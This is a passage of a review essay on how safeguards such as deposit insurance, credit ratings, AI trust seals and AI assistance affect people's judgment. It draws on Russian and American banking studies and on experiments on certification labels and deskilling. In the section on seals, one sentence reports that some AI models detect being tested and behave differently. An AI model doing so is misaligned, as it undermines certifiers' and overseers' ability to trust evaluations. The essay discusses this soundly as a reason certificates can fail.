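Many of Russia's largest retail banks became insolvent in the 1990s, especially in the 1998 crisis, and tens of thousands of people did not get their money back. Depositors learned from this. *Sophisticated Discipline in Nascent Deposit Markets* reports that, before Russia had deposit insurance, households and firms moved money away from weaker banks, particularly after 1998. They also seem to have judged how stable a bank would be from its interest rate and capital together.

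In 2004 the Russian government began to insure households' deposits but not those of firms. Karas, Pyle and Schoors (2013), in *Deposit Insurance, Banking Crises, and Market Discipline*, used firms as a control group. They measured how much households' sensitivity to bank capital changed after insurance was introduced, then subtracted the change for firms to remove anything that affected both groups equally. Households' sensitivity fell markedly. In an earlier version, *The effect of deposit insurance on market discipline*, firms' sensitivity did not fall, and a small banking crisis in the same year could not explain the difference. Karas and his co-authors also found that insurance weakened depositors' usual tendency to become more watchful in a crisis.

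A loss of incentive alone can explain these results. At the start of 2005, the average insured account held about $500, and the scheme fully covered 98% of accounts. Suppose a weak bank has a 5% chance of failing within a year, a strong one has a 1% chance, and depositors in a failed bank lose everything that isn't insured. Without insurance, moving $500 to the strong bank saves a household $20 a year on average. If insurance covers 60% of the loss, the saving drops to $8, and with full cover it is zero. A firm with $100,000 and no insurance would still save $4,000. Consistent with this, another study, *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline*, found that discipline fell significantly where insurance covered more than 60% of deposits and disappeared where it covered all of them.

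Russian households had been avoiding weak banks shortly before 2004, so at least some of them could tell which banks were weak. Nobody has shown that they lost this ability, because Russia kept deposit insurance and raised its limits.

The banks changed as well. Karas and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a bank funded mostly by households would lose more discipline than one funded mostly by firms. Among private Russian banks, risk later rose more at those that depended more on households, and they failed more often. State-owned and foreign-owned banks, whose customers had felt protected all along, served as a control group. Kuwabara had suspected that enforcement might keep bad sellers in business, and here a safeguard seemed to make the banks it covered less trustworthy at a time when their customers had the least reason to notice.

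### American state schemes, 1908 to the 1920s

Russia's deposit insurance is still in place, but the schemes of several American states collapsed. Eight states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. Each set up a fund that member banks paid for and the state did not guarantee. Most of these states required state-chartered banks to join, and the rest let them choose. The Supreme Court ruled that nationally chartered banks could not join.

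*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2019) used data on almost 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920. Calomiris and Jaremski measured how insured state banks changed relative to national banks in the same states, then subtracted the general difference between state and national banks in the region. They estimated that insurance increased deposits by about 31% and loans by about 25%. Insured banks also cut their cash by 3.5 percentage points of assets and their capital by 2.6 points, and both cuts made them more likely to fail.

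Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that had no effect until further laws put them into operation in 1911 and 1916. Deposits moved to state banks when the insurance began, not when legislators first voted for it. This timing helps rule out the possibility that something else in those states, such as a farming boom, produced both the laws and the growth.

Calomiris and Jaremski then tested whether depositors still reacted to signs of weakness. The table gives their estimates of the difference in deposit growth over two years between two state banks that are otherwise alike.

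| Difference between the two banks | Effect on deposit growth without insurance | Effect with insurance |
|---|---|---|
| One point more capital | +4.4% | +3.6% |
| Ten points more of assets in loans | −2.0% | +1.5% |
| One point more of assets in foreclosed property | −1.8% | +1.4% |

Without insurance, banks with many loans or much foreclosed property attracted fewer deposits. With insurance, neither seemed to deter depositors. Calomiris and Jaremski conclude that insured depositors disregarded the usual warning signs, but one of their own results fits this less well: depositors' reaction to capital fell by only about a fifth. Part of the remaining reaction may be arithmetic. A bank with a lot of capital relative to its assets tends to have few deposits, so the same sum of new money raises its deposits by a larger percentage, even if its customers know little about its capital.

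The reaction to capital also varied from year to year. The next table shows the extra deposit growth over the preceding two years for each extra point of capital.

| Year | Uninsured state banks | Insured state banks |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1912 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1914 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 1916 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| 1918 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 1920 | 3.3% | 1.4% |

In 1910 and 1912 the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. From 1914 on, the figure for insured banks hardly moved, while that for uninsured banks more than doubled in 1916 and rose again in 1920. The First World War had pushed up crop prices, and banks were lending to farmers who expected the prices to last. Uninsured depositors seem to have become more careful at times during this boom, while insured ones did not. Karas and his colleagues found a similarly muted reaction to a crisis in Russia. If insured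 depositors had been steadily losing skill, the figure for insured banks would more likely have declined steadily.

After crop prices collapsed in the early 1920s, all the insurance schemes suspended during the decade, and depositors lost money in every state except Texas. The extra growth that insurance had brought to state banks was gone by 1922. Depositors had therefore reacted within about two years, but that shows only that they had become less willing to use these banks. To show that their judgment had recovered, researchers would need to know whether they left the weakest banks first. This episode is the part of the history most like an experiment in removing a safeguard, but it has the poorest records, as many states stopped publishing accounts for individual banks, or published less, in the 1920s.

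The evidence on bankers is clearer. A state bank could leave the failing insurance funds by taking a national charter, and between 1920 and 1929 about 5.5% of state banks in the insurance states did so, compared with 0.7% in neighbouring states. The banks that left had about twice as much capital as the average state bank. In Kansas, where joining was voluntary, banks that stayed out had more capital than members from the start, and the gap grew. A Kansas saver could have taken membership as a mild warning about a bank, although it was meant to reassure savers.

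### Bank runs, and depositors who could never judge a bank

Market discipline also has drawbacks. A bank cannot call in all its loans at once, so even one with sound loans can fail if enough depositors ask for their money on the same day. Depositors who hear that others are withdrawing therefore have a reason to do the same, whatever they think of the bank. Deposit insurance removes that reason. In *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline*, a review written after the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic Bank, Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt (2024) count preventing contagious runs as the benefit of deposit insurance and excessive risk-taking by banks as its drawback. A guarantee must be credible to stop a run, and those of the small state funds in the 1920s were not. Calomiris and Jaremski know of no study of the funds' collapse that found they limited runs.

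Most depositors may also have had little judgment to lose, with insurance replacing only a guess or a habit of copying the neighbours. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013) describes the people whom insurance protects as small and presumably uninformed. Both this description and that of Russia's sophisticated depositors can be true, despite the apparent conflict, because studies of deposit flows track amounts of money. A minority of attentive savers with large balances could therefore produce all the discipline that researchers observe, even if no other depositor had ever read a balance sheet.

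When the US Congress created federal deposit insurance in the 1930s, it insured deposits only up to $5,000. According to Anderson, Richardson and Yang, in *Deposit Insurance and Depositor Monitoring*, the cap was meant to prevent bank runs by small depositors while firms and investors, who had more at stake and knew more, kept monitoring the banks.

Depositors can respond to a cap on deposit insurance. Atmaca, Kirschenmann and colleagues, in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Ownership, and Depositor Behavior*, studied a large bank that a government took over in a crisis and later returned to private owners. Before the takeover, many customers kept their balances just below the insured limit. They stopped while the state owned the bank and resumed when it became private again, by which time the limit was five times as high. A period of complete safety had not made them forget how to protect themselves.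 But they only had to know the limit and their own balance. Like the homeowner reading her contract, they were judging the guarantee, and their behaviour doesn't show whether they could have judged the bank.

### Credit ratings before and after the crisis of 2007 and 2008

In 1987 Shapiro already doubted that bond buyers judged securities for themselves, though most are institutions with the staff and money to do so. She noted that companies issuing bonds paid the firms that rated them and shaped their deals to get the ratings they wanted. She also described "renting a rating," in which the seller of a low-grade security with no track record bought a guarantee from a reputable insurer. Overworked credit analysts looked at the insurer instead of the project and gave the security a good rating. Investors then relied on the rating, so possibly nobody had studied the project.

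Something similar happened on a far larger scale in the 2000s. Banks bundled home loans, many made to borrowers with poor credit, into securities, and agencies such as Moody's gave most of these, by value, the top rating of triple-A. Many investors bought them without analysing the loans. The US Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. When the downgrades began in 2007, many investors quickly stopped buying whole classes of securities, including sound ones. Without their own analysis, they had little means of telling good securities from bad ones.

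Few of these investors can have lost the ability to judge such securities, because the more complicated kinds were fairly new and many buyers had never learned to analyse them. They also had little incentive to learn. Banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, many funds' rules set a minimum rating, and a manager who doubted triple-A securities and refused to buy them would have earned less than competitors while the boom lasted.

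In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, published principles for reducing reliance on credit ratings. It asked authorities to remove ratings from laws and regulations where they could, partly because a single downgrade could oblige many investors to sell at once. It asked banks, investment managers and institutional investors to make their own credit assessments and to employ enough qualified staff to do so. They could still use ratings, but not mechanically. The board expected large banks to assess everything they held, but accepted that small ones might lack the resources. It found uneven progress when it reviewed the work in 2014. Regulators could remove a reference to ratings by amending a rule, but institutions had to hire and train analysts, and pay them even in years when the ratings would probably have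 been good enough.

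## Seals, certificates and warnings on AI systems, 2021 to 2026

Someone deciding whether to let an AI invest an inheritance usually has neither the expertise nor the access to test the system. Foundations, standards bodies and researchers have therefore proposed seals for AI, modelled on the labels for organic food and energy use. Psychologists have been testing people's reactions to such assurances since about 2021, but they have mostly studied whether the assurances increase trust, and seldom whether people trust the systems that deserve it.

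### The argument for independent certificates

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue for certification by bodies with no stake in the AI industry. They start from what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth, so owners of good cars stop selling. A developer who spends heavily on safety has a similar problem, because a careless rival can make the same claims. Investors can't easily tell the two apart either. In a survey the paper cites, 73% of 56 venture capital practitioners thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

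Voluntary disclosure doesn't solve the problem because firms have a reason to publish little. Regulators, plaintiffs and competitors can use any weaknesses a firm documents against it. An outside certifier could check firms' claims and give buyers results they can compare.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine systems in actual use, keep examining them after release, and require evidence of benefit for the higher grades. They compared ten existing laws, standards and labels and found none that combined all these requirements with a signal buyers could use. They respond to the objection that buyers may not care by arguing that a certificate has to become part of purchasing rules, insurance and investment decisions. SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how companies protect customer data, spread because corporate buyers began to demand it. In June 2026 Connecticut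 passed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to verify AI systems.

If the certifier is competent, a user who can't test an AI makes better choices by following the seal than by guessing. Relying on the seal is then good judgment, even if the user knows nothing else about the system.

### How people respond to a label

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable evidence, from a survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Each person chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss seal that auditors award to digital services on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. After reading, they rated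 both uses again, imagining that the AI had the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively.

The study had no control group that rated the systems twice without a label, so some of the increase may come from participants guessing what the researchers expected. Between the two ratings, the survey asked them whether they would be more likely to accept a decision from an AI with a label. Participants saw only short descriptions of the systems, and the study did not vary the systems' quality. The foundation that owns the label paid a small part of the study's costs but had no role in the research.

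Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people. Some worried that the label, which gave no figure for how often the AI was right, might encourage "blind trust". Only two of the 12 found that the criterion "fair user interaction" meant what they had expected.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. This fits Shapiro's point that people who rely on a guardian still have to decide whether to trust the guardian. In the Swiss survey, 86% wanted a government or a non-governmental organisation to award the label, and 5% wanted a company to do so. People may also trust an AI because of a reputation that nobody meant as a certificate. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues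 that people find AI answers more credible when they appear inside a search engine or email program they already trust.

Participants in Wischnewski's study understood seals for formal verification the least and wanted them the most. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, give an example for a robo-advisor, a program that gives investment advice or manages a customer's money. Part of it can be written as:

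for every customer x: if x is averse to risk, then the portfolio f(x) is low-risk

A proof of this would cover customers with unusual combinations of answers that no tester had thought of. It would not show that the portfolio will make money, or that the program's definition of "low-risk" is sensible.

To see whether such a proof affects investors, Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. They randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: an AI with no quality assurance, an AI with a certificate from TÜV (a German body best known for inspecting cars), an AI with a mathematical proof that it works correctly, or a human with a certificate.

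| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with certificate | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with proof | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human with certificate | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the three AI groups. Tausch and colleagues cite the higher median investment in the AI with a proof and suggest that seals may affect behaviour without people noticing. But participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices could change the median substantially. The mean investment was about €4,300 higher for the AI with a proof than for the one with no assurance. Given how widely the sums varied, the true effect of a proof could range from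 a fall of about €3,000 to a rise of about €12,000.

The proof did clearly make people feel they understood the AI better, although its description contained very little about how the AI chose investments. If a seal gives people this feeling without the knowledge to justify it, they may see less need to find out more. Tausch and colleagues did not test this.

The weak response to the certificate may have been good judgment. Its description stated that certification did not ensure the AI worked correctly, and participants who read this had little reason to invest more. But people sometimes take a seal to cover more than it does. In a 1999 study cited by Tausch and colleagues, consumers took the WebTrust seal, which covered an online shop's business and security practices, as a sign that the products were good.

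At the end of the experiment, participants learned that the adviser had either earned 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. On average, they rated its dependability 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. Tausch and colleagues find it worrying that one result influenced participants so much more than a proof did, since markets affect returns whatever the adviser does. However, participants also read that the adviser's strategy was partly responsible, so they had some reason to change their minds.

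Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, got a much stronger response with a simpler label. She showed 100 people pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, most of them with a green, yellow or red light that supposedly indicated how far the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust and intention to use rose from red to yellow to green, and participants were willing to pay more for a better light. An advertising slogan made no difference.

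Pfeuffer concludes that such labels help people calibrate their trust, but she assigned the lights at random to fictional products, so there was no real quality for anyone's trust to match. The experiment shows that people follow a label when they have little other information, and they would presumably have followed a false one just as readily. In an exploratory analysis, participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to both green and red lights. If that result is replicated, knowing about AI may not protect buyers from a wrong label.

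To find out whether a seal improves calibration, researchers would have to give people good and bad systems, put seals on some of each, and measure how well people tell them apart. A study of website seals by Adam and others (2020), which Tausch and colleagues cite, comes closer because it compared websites at different levels of trustworthiness. Seals raised trust in the less trustworthy sites but added nothing once a site was trustworthy enough. A seal that any site could display would therefore narrow the gap in trust between good and bad sites, making people worse at telling them apart, but a seal that only good sites could earn would not.

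A rise in trust doesn't necessarily mean that people check less. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students and nearly all frequent chatbot users. About two-thirds said they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it, and those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so (r = .01, 95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may exaggerate how much they check. After Pyae excluded five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation was −.12, so trusting users may still check slightly less.

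### A human supervisor as reassurance

Organisations also reassure people by telling them that a human supervises the AI. Naomi Aoki's 2021 online experiment, announced in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, dealt with public trust in AI and the importance of assuring people that "humans are still in the decision loop". Such an assurance can raise trust whether or not the human catches any mistakes.

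In-Mind's research review *Human oversight of AI* finds strong evidence that adding a human overseer makes people more willing to adopt AI, but limited evidence that the overseer reduces the risks. Patients may assume that a doctor can explain the AI's diagnosis or overrule it, when the doctor can do neither.

The article describes a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, supervised by doctors who would be right 80% of the time on their own. Among 100 patients, the AI makes ten mistakes. Suppose a doctor corrects all ten but also replaces one in nine of the AI's 90 correct diagnoses with a wrong one. The hospital still makes ten mistakes, but with different patients. If the doctor corrected only half of the AI's mistakes, overruling more than one in 18 of its correct diagnoses would leave the hospital with more mistakes than the AI alone. A patient who chooses this hospital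 because a doctor checks the AI is relying on a safeguard that may not reduce mistakes.

### Warnings, refusals and visible filters

Labels can also make people more wary. NIM's *transparency without trust* reports a market research institute's experiment in which all participants saw the same product advertisement. Half were told it was a photo and half that it was AI-generated. Those who thought it was AI-generated judged it more negatively and were less inclined to click on it, though the effect was small. Because the picture was identical, the label changed people's attitudes without helping them notice anything more in it.

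The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is similarly limited because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike. It may make readers stricter in general, but it doesn't show them which answers to doubt. It could help them tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to look something up. Older research on automation gives little reason to expect much from the notice, since people in experiments by Skitka and by Bahner and colleagues made many errors even after a reminder to check the machine.

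A warning that appears only on suspect items is more informative than one that appears on everything, but it can also affect how people see the unmarked items. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied warnings on false news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When only some of the false headlines carried a warning, people found the unmarked ones slightly more believable than people who saw no warnings did. Those who saw the warnings may have assumed that somebody had checked the unmarked headlines too.

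People who see a chatbot refuse some requests might assume that its other answers have been checked. A filter that removes factual errors does make the remaining answers more reliable. But most refusals concern harmful requests, and a chatbot's refusal to help build a weapon is no evidence that its tax advice is correct.

Even a good error filter makes users' judgment hard to measure. Suppose 20 of an AI's 100 answers are wrong, and a filter blocks 15 of those and none of the right ones. Only five of the remaining 85 answers are wrong, or about 6%, so users should accept more of what they see. But the filter missed those five, and people may also find them harder to spot. A user who once caught ten of the 20 errors might catch only one of the five without having lost any skill. This is one reason a removal experiment has to give both groups the same answers to judge.

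People who feel protected may also take bigger risks, which economists call risk compensation. The robo-advisor experiment gives a little evidence on this, since handing over more of the inheritance meant taking more risk. Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly increased the amount people handed over, but the money was imaginary, and people might treat their own savings differently.

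### When a seal becomes less reliable

Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention several reasons a certificate might stop being accurate. The AI industry can gain influence over the certifiers. Some AI models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Systems and the ways people use them also change after release. The Digital Trust Label is valid for three years, with two further audits in that time, while AI developers often release new versions within months.

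Suppose that 70 of 100 AI systems are sound, and that a certifier passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. It certifies 63 sound systems and three unsound ones, so about 95% of certified systems are sound. If the certifier gets worse and passes 60% of the unsound systems, it certifies 18 of them along with the same 63 sound ones, and the share of certified systems that are sound falls to about 78%.

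The seal looks the same as before, so the public sees only that 81 systems have it instead of 66, and could easily mistake the increase for progress in AI safety. Investors who relied on triple-A ratings for mortgage securities were in much the same position before 2007.

How much this harms users depends on what they could have done without the seal. Suppose some users can't test systems at all, while others can run their own checks, which pass 90% of sound systems and 50% of unsound ones. The table shows, for each kind of user, what share of the systems they accept are sound, assuming their mistakes are unrelated to the certifier's.

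| How the user chooses | Share sound |
|---|---|
| At random, without a seal | 70% |
| Own checks only | 81% |
| Reliable seal only | 95% |
| Reliable seal and own checks | 97% |
| Unreliable seal only | 78% |
| Unreliable seal and own checks | 86% |

Users who can't test AI systems choose better with even the unreliable seal than they would by guessing, which supports the case for certification. They are overconfident, though, if they still believe that 95% of certified systems are sound.

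While the seal is reliable, users who can test systems themselves gain little by doing so, since checking raises the share of sound systems only from 95% to 97%. Many would sensibly stop. If the seal then becomes unreliable, their share falls to 78%, slightly below the 81% they could have reached without any seal. They can recover by checking again if they find out in time and still know how. If they have lost the skill, they must either rely on the unreliable seal or guess.

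Users are slow to learn from personal experience that a seal has become unreliable. Someone who uses five certified systems still has about a 28% chance of encountering no unsound ones after the seal has become unreliable. The chance of encountering at least one was already about 21% when the seal was reliable, so a single bad experience is weak evidence of a change. Learning from experience also requires users to recognise an unsound system when they use it, which they may not do if an AI gives plausible medical advice.

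A missing seal is also hard to interpret, because its meaning depends on whether certification is compulsory. If every system must be tested and the certifier is reliable, only seven of the 34 that fail are sound (21%), so a buyer should avoid systems without a seal. If certification is voluntary and half the systems apply, regardless of their quality, about 57% of those without a seal are sound, because most of them were never tested. Pfeuffer's participants rated products without a light about the same as those with a yellow one, which would be reasonable under the voluntary scheme but far too generous under the compulsory one.

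Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and to submit to independent oversight, including regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results. Users would also benefit from a published error rate. If independent testers using accurate tests re-examined 50 randomly chosen certified systems, they would expect to find two or three unsound ones while the seal was reliable and about 11 after it became unreliable.

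## Judgment after AI assistance is taken away, 2021 to 2026

A buyer who has relied on a seal can go back to testing systems herself if she still knows how. Since 2021, researchers have increasingly studied whether people keep such skills while an AI does the work. In their position paper *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) fear a vicious circle in which people who let language models think for them lose skill and motivation, and then become less able to judge how far to trust the models. They argue that researchers should measure this danger.

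Most of the available studies are about AI help, not safeguards. Help gives people an answer, while a safeguard stops bad answers from reaching them or limits the damage. But a chatbot that solves problems and a filter that removes wrong solutions both leave the user with little need to check, and the studies are relevant here only where help and safeguards share this effect. Most of these studies also test whether people can do a task unaided, such as adding fractions or finding polyps, not whether they can tell a reliable AI from an unreliable one.

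### Skills people lose and skills they never gain

Suppose pupils who know little about a topic score 40% on a test. After practice, those who worked alone score 70% and those who used a chatbot score 58%. The chatbot users have improved, but by 12 points less. Now suppose experienced workers fall from 70% to 58% after a year with a chatbot, while colleagues without one stay at 70%. A test given only at the end would show the same 12-point gap in both cases, so an earlier test is needed to distinguish a loss from a smaller gain.

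The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), found no gain once the AI was taken away. Nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, another had a version that gave hints designed with teachers, and a control group had only textbooks and notes.

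During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the hint-giving one by 127%. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the hint-giving one scored about the same as the control group. The pupils were learning new material, so the lower grades mean they learned less, not that they forgot anything. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that they also overestimated how much they had learned.

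Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, came closer to testing for a loss of skill, because they chose skills that most adults already have. In three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, they gave randomly chosen participants GPT-5 for a series of problems, removed it without warning, and then gave everyone the same three final problems. The table shows the results on those three.

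| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues kept only people who had solved at least three of the first 12 problems, and someone who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the AI. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only six of the 191 with AI. In the second experiment they selected people with a short test before the AI was available, and the gap on the final problems shrank from 17 points to six.

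Some of that gap comes from people giving up. In the second experiment, former AI users solved about 79% of the final problems they attempted and the control group about 83%. Participants weren't paid more for solving more problems, so those who had just watched an AI solve eleven may not have wanted to do the next three themselves. The control group had also just practised on those eleven. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to make someone forget how to do fractions, and Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take. They tested people only immediately afterwards, so the effect might have worn off by the next day.

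Results also varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and scored on average 11 points lower than they had on the first test. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost exactly as many as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, and someone in a hurry may be more likely both to ask for answers and to skip problems later.

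### Endoscopists who had an AI detector

In colonoscopy, the AI works more like a safeguard. A doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, some of which could become cancer, while software marks possible polyps on the screen. The doctor is supposed to keep looking but may come to depend on the marks.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. Inexperience cannot explain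 the fall, because all the endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

This design can show a loss, since the doctors had the skill beforehand, but it can't show that AI caused the loss. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for such reasons in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Better doctors may have had more to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to fall by chance when measured again.

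Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start.

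Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients while examining others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Any harm may therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was on. If the Polish doctors kept that habit when examining patients without AI, they were searching less of the screen and could have gone back to searching all of it.

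But the Norwegian results don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some harm. Three of the seven did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

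### Four weeks of judging the news with an AI

Telling real news from fake is closer to judging trustworthiness. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked 67 people to do this in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four headlines with pictures, half of them fake. They then discussed the same items with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed every item the AI got wrong, so participants had good reason to follow it.

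Talking to the AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items at the end of a session was 15.3 points lower in the last week than in the first. Almost all the decline was in fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. This pattern lowers d′, meaning that people became worse at telling fake news from real, not just more inclined to believe everything.

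The loss may not last. Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, and their performance there fell by 6.8 points over four weeks, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people were tired or temporarily dependent on the AI after using it and partly recovered between sessions. No group judged news for four weeks without AI, so the study can't separate the AI's effect from fatigue, boredom or differences in how hard the items were. The clearest result is that people were no better at spotting new fake items after three sessions with an AI that explained which items were fake and why. Even so, 18 of the 67 participants had moved from scepticism towards feeling that the AI was teaching them.

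### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people who have an AI to ask still decline to answer when they have no basis for an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI nearly always answered wrongly.

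In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it only 6%. The other experiments gave similar results, even when the advice appeared automatically. Across the conditions with no reward for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI 9.2%. Yet AI raised confidence from about 30 to 76 on a scale of 0 to 100 in the experiment that measured it.

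Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants ten cents for each right answer, deducted ten for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. Under those rules, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers reminded participants of the payments before every question, those without AI declined 41% of the time, were right 27% of the time and wrong 32%, and lost about half a cent per question. Those with AI declined 8% of the time, were right 16% of the time and wrong 76%, and lost about six cents per question.

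Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know it was wrong and got no feedback that would have revealed it. Anyone used to chatbots answering film questions well might reasonably have expected good answers here too, and newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. When payments were at stake, participants asked the AI less often and got more answers right, and in two of the three experiments with payments, those who had AI also declined to answer more often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI had affected participants' willingness to hold back, not their capacity to. The researchers never took the AI away from anyone who had it, so the experiments cannot show whether people would then decline to answer as readily as before.

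### Verification Learning Theory

People who have seen an AI get things right have less reason to check it, and if they don't check, they get no practice. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model of how people learn to judge claims against evidence. In the model, a person reads a claim and the evidence for it, sees an AI's verdict, gives an answer, and then reads a correct explanation from another source. The explanation names the rule that decides the case.

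One of his examples is the claim that a sports drink helps adults who don't exercise regularly, when the only trial was in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgment, because a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. A person makes a "check" by deciding whether the evidence meets that rule's condition before reading the explanation. A failed attempt still counts as a check, but copying the AI's verdict does not.

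The model starts with how reliable the AI seems:

perceived reliability = (κ × ρ₀ + m) ÷ (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability people were told to expect, κ is the number of observed verdicts that statement is worth to them, n is the number of verdicts they have seen, and m is the number of those that proved right. Suppose a user hears that the AI is wrong 20% of the time and gives this statement the weight of five verdicts, so ρ₀ = 0.80 and κ = 5. Perceived reliability starts at 0.80. If the next 20 verdicts are all right, it rises to (5 × 0.80 + 20) ÷ (5 + 20) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and the warning has lost most of its effect. If four of the 20 are wrong, it stays at (4 + 16) ÷ 25 = 0.80.

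In this model, the user's estimate also falls slowly after a good record, because old and new verdicts count equally. If the AI that had been right 20 times in a row began to get half its verdicts wrong, ten more verdicts would lower the estimate only to 29 ÷ 35, or about 0.83.

Perceived reliability then affects the probability of checking, q:

q = T + (1 − T) × h

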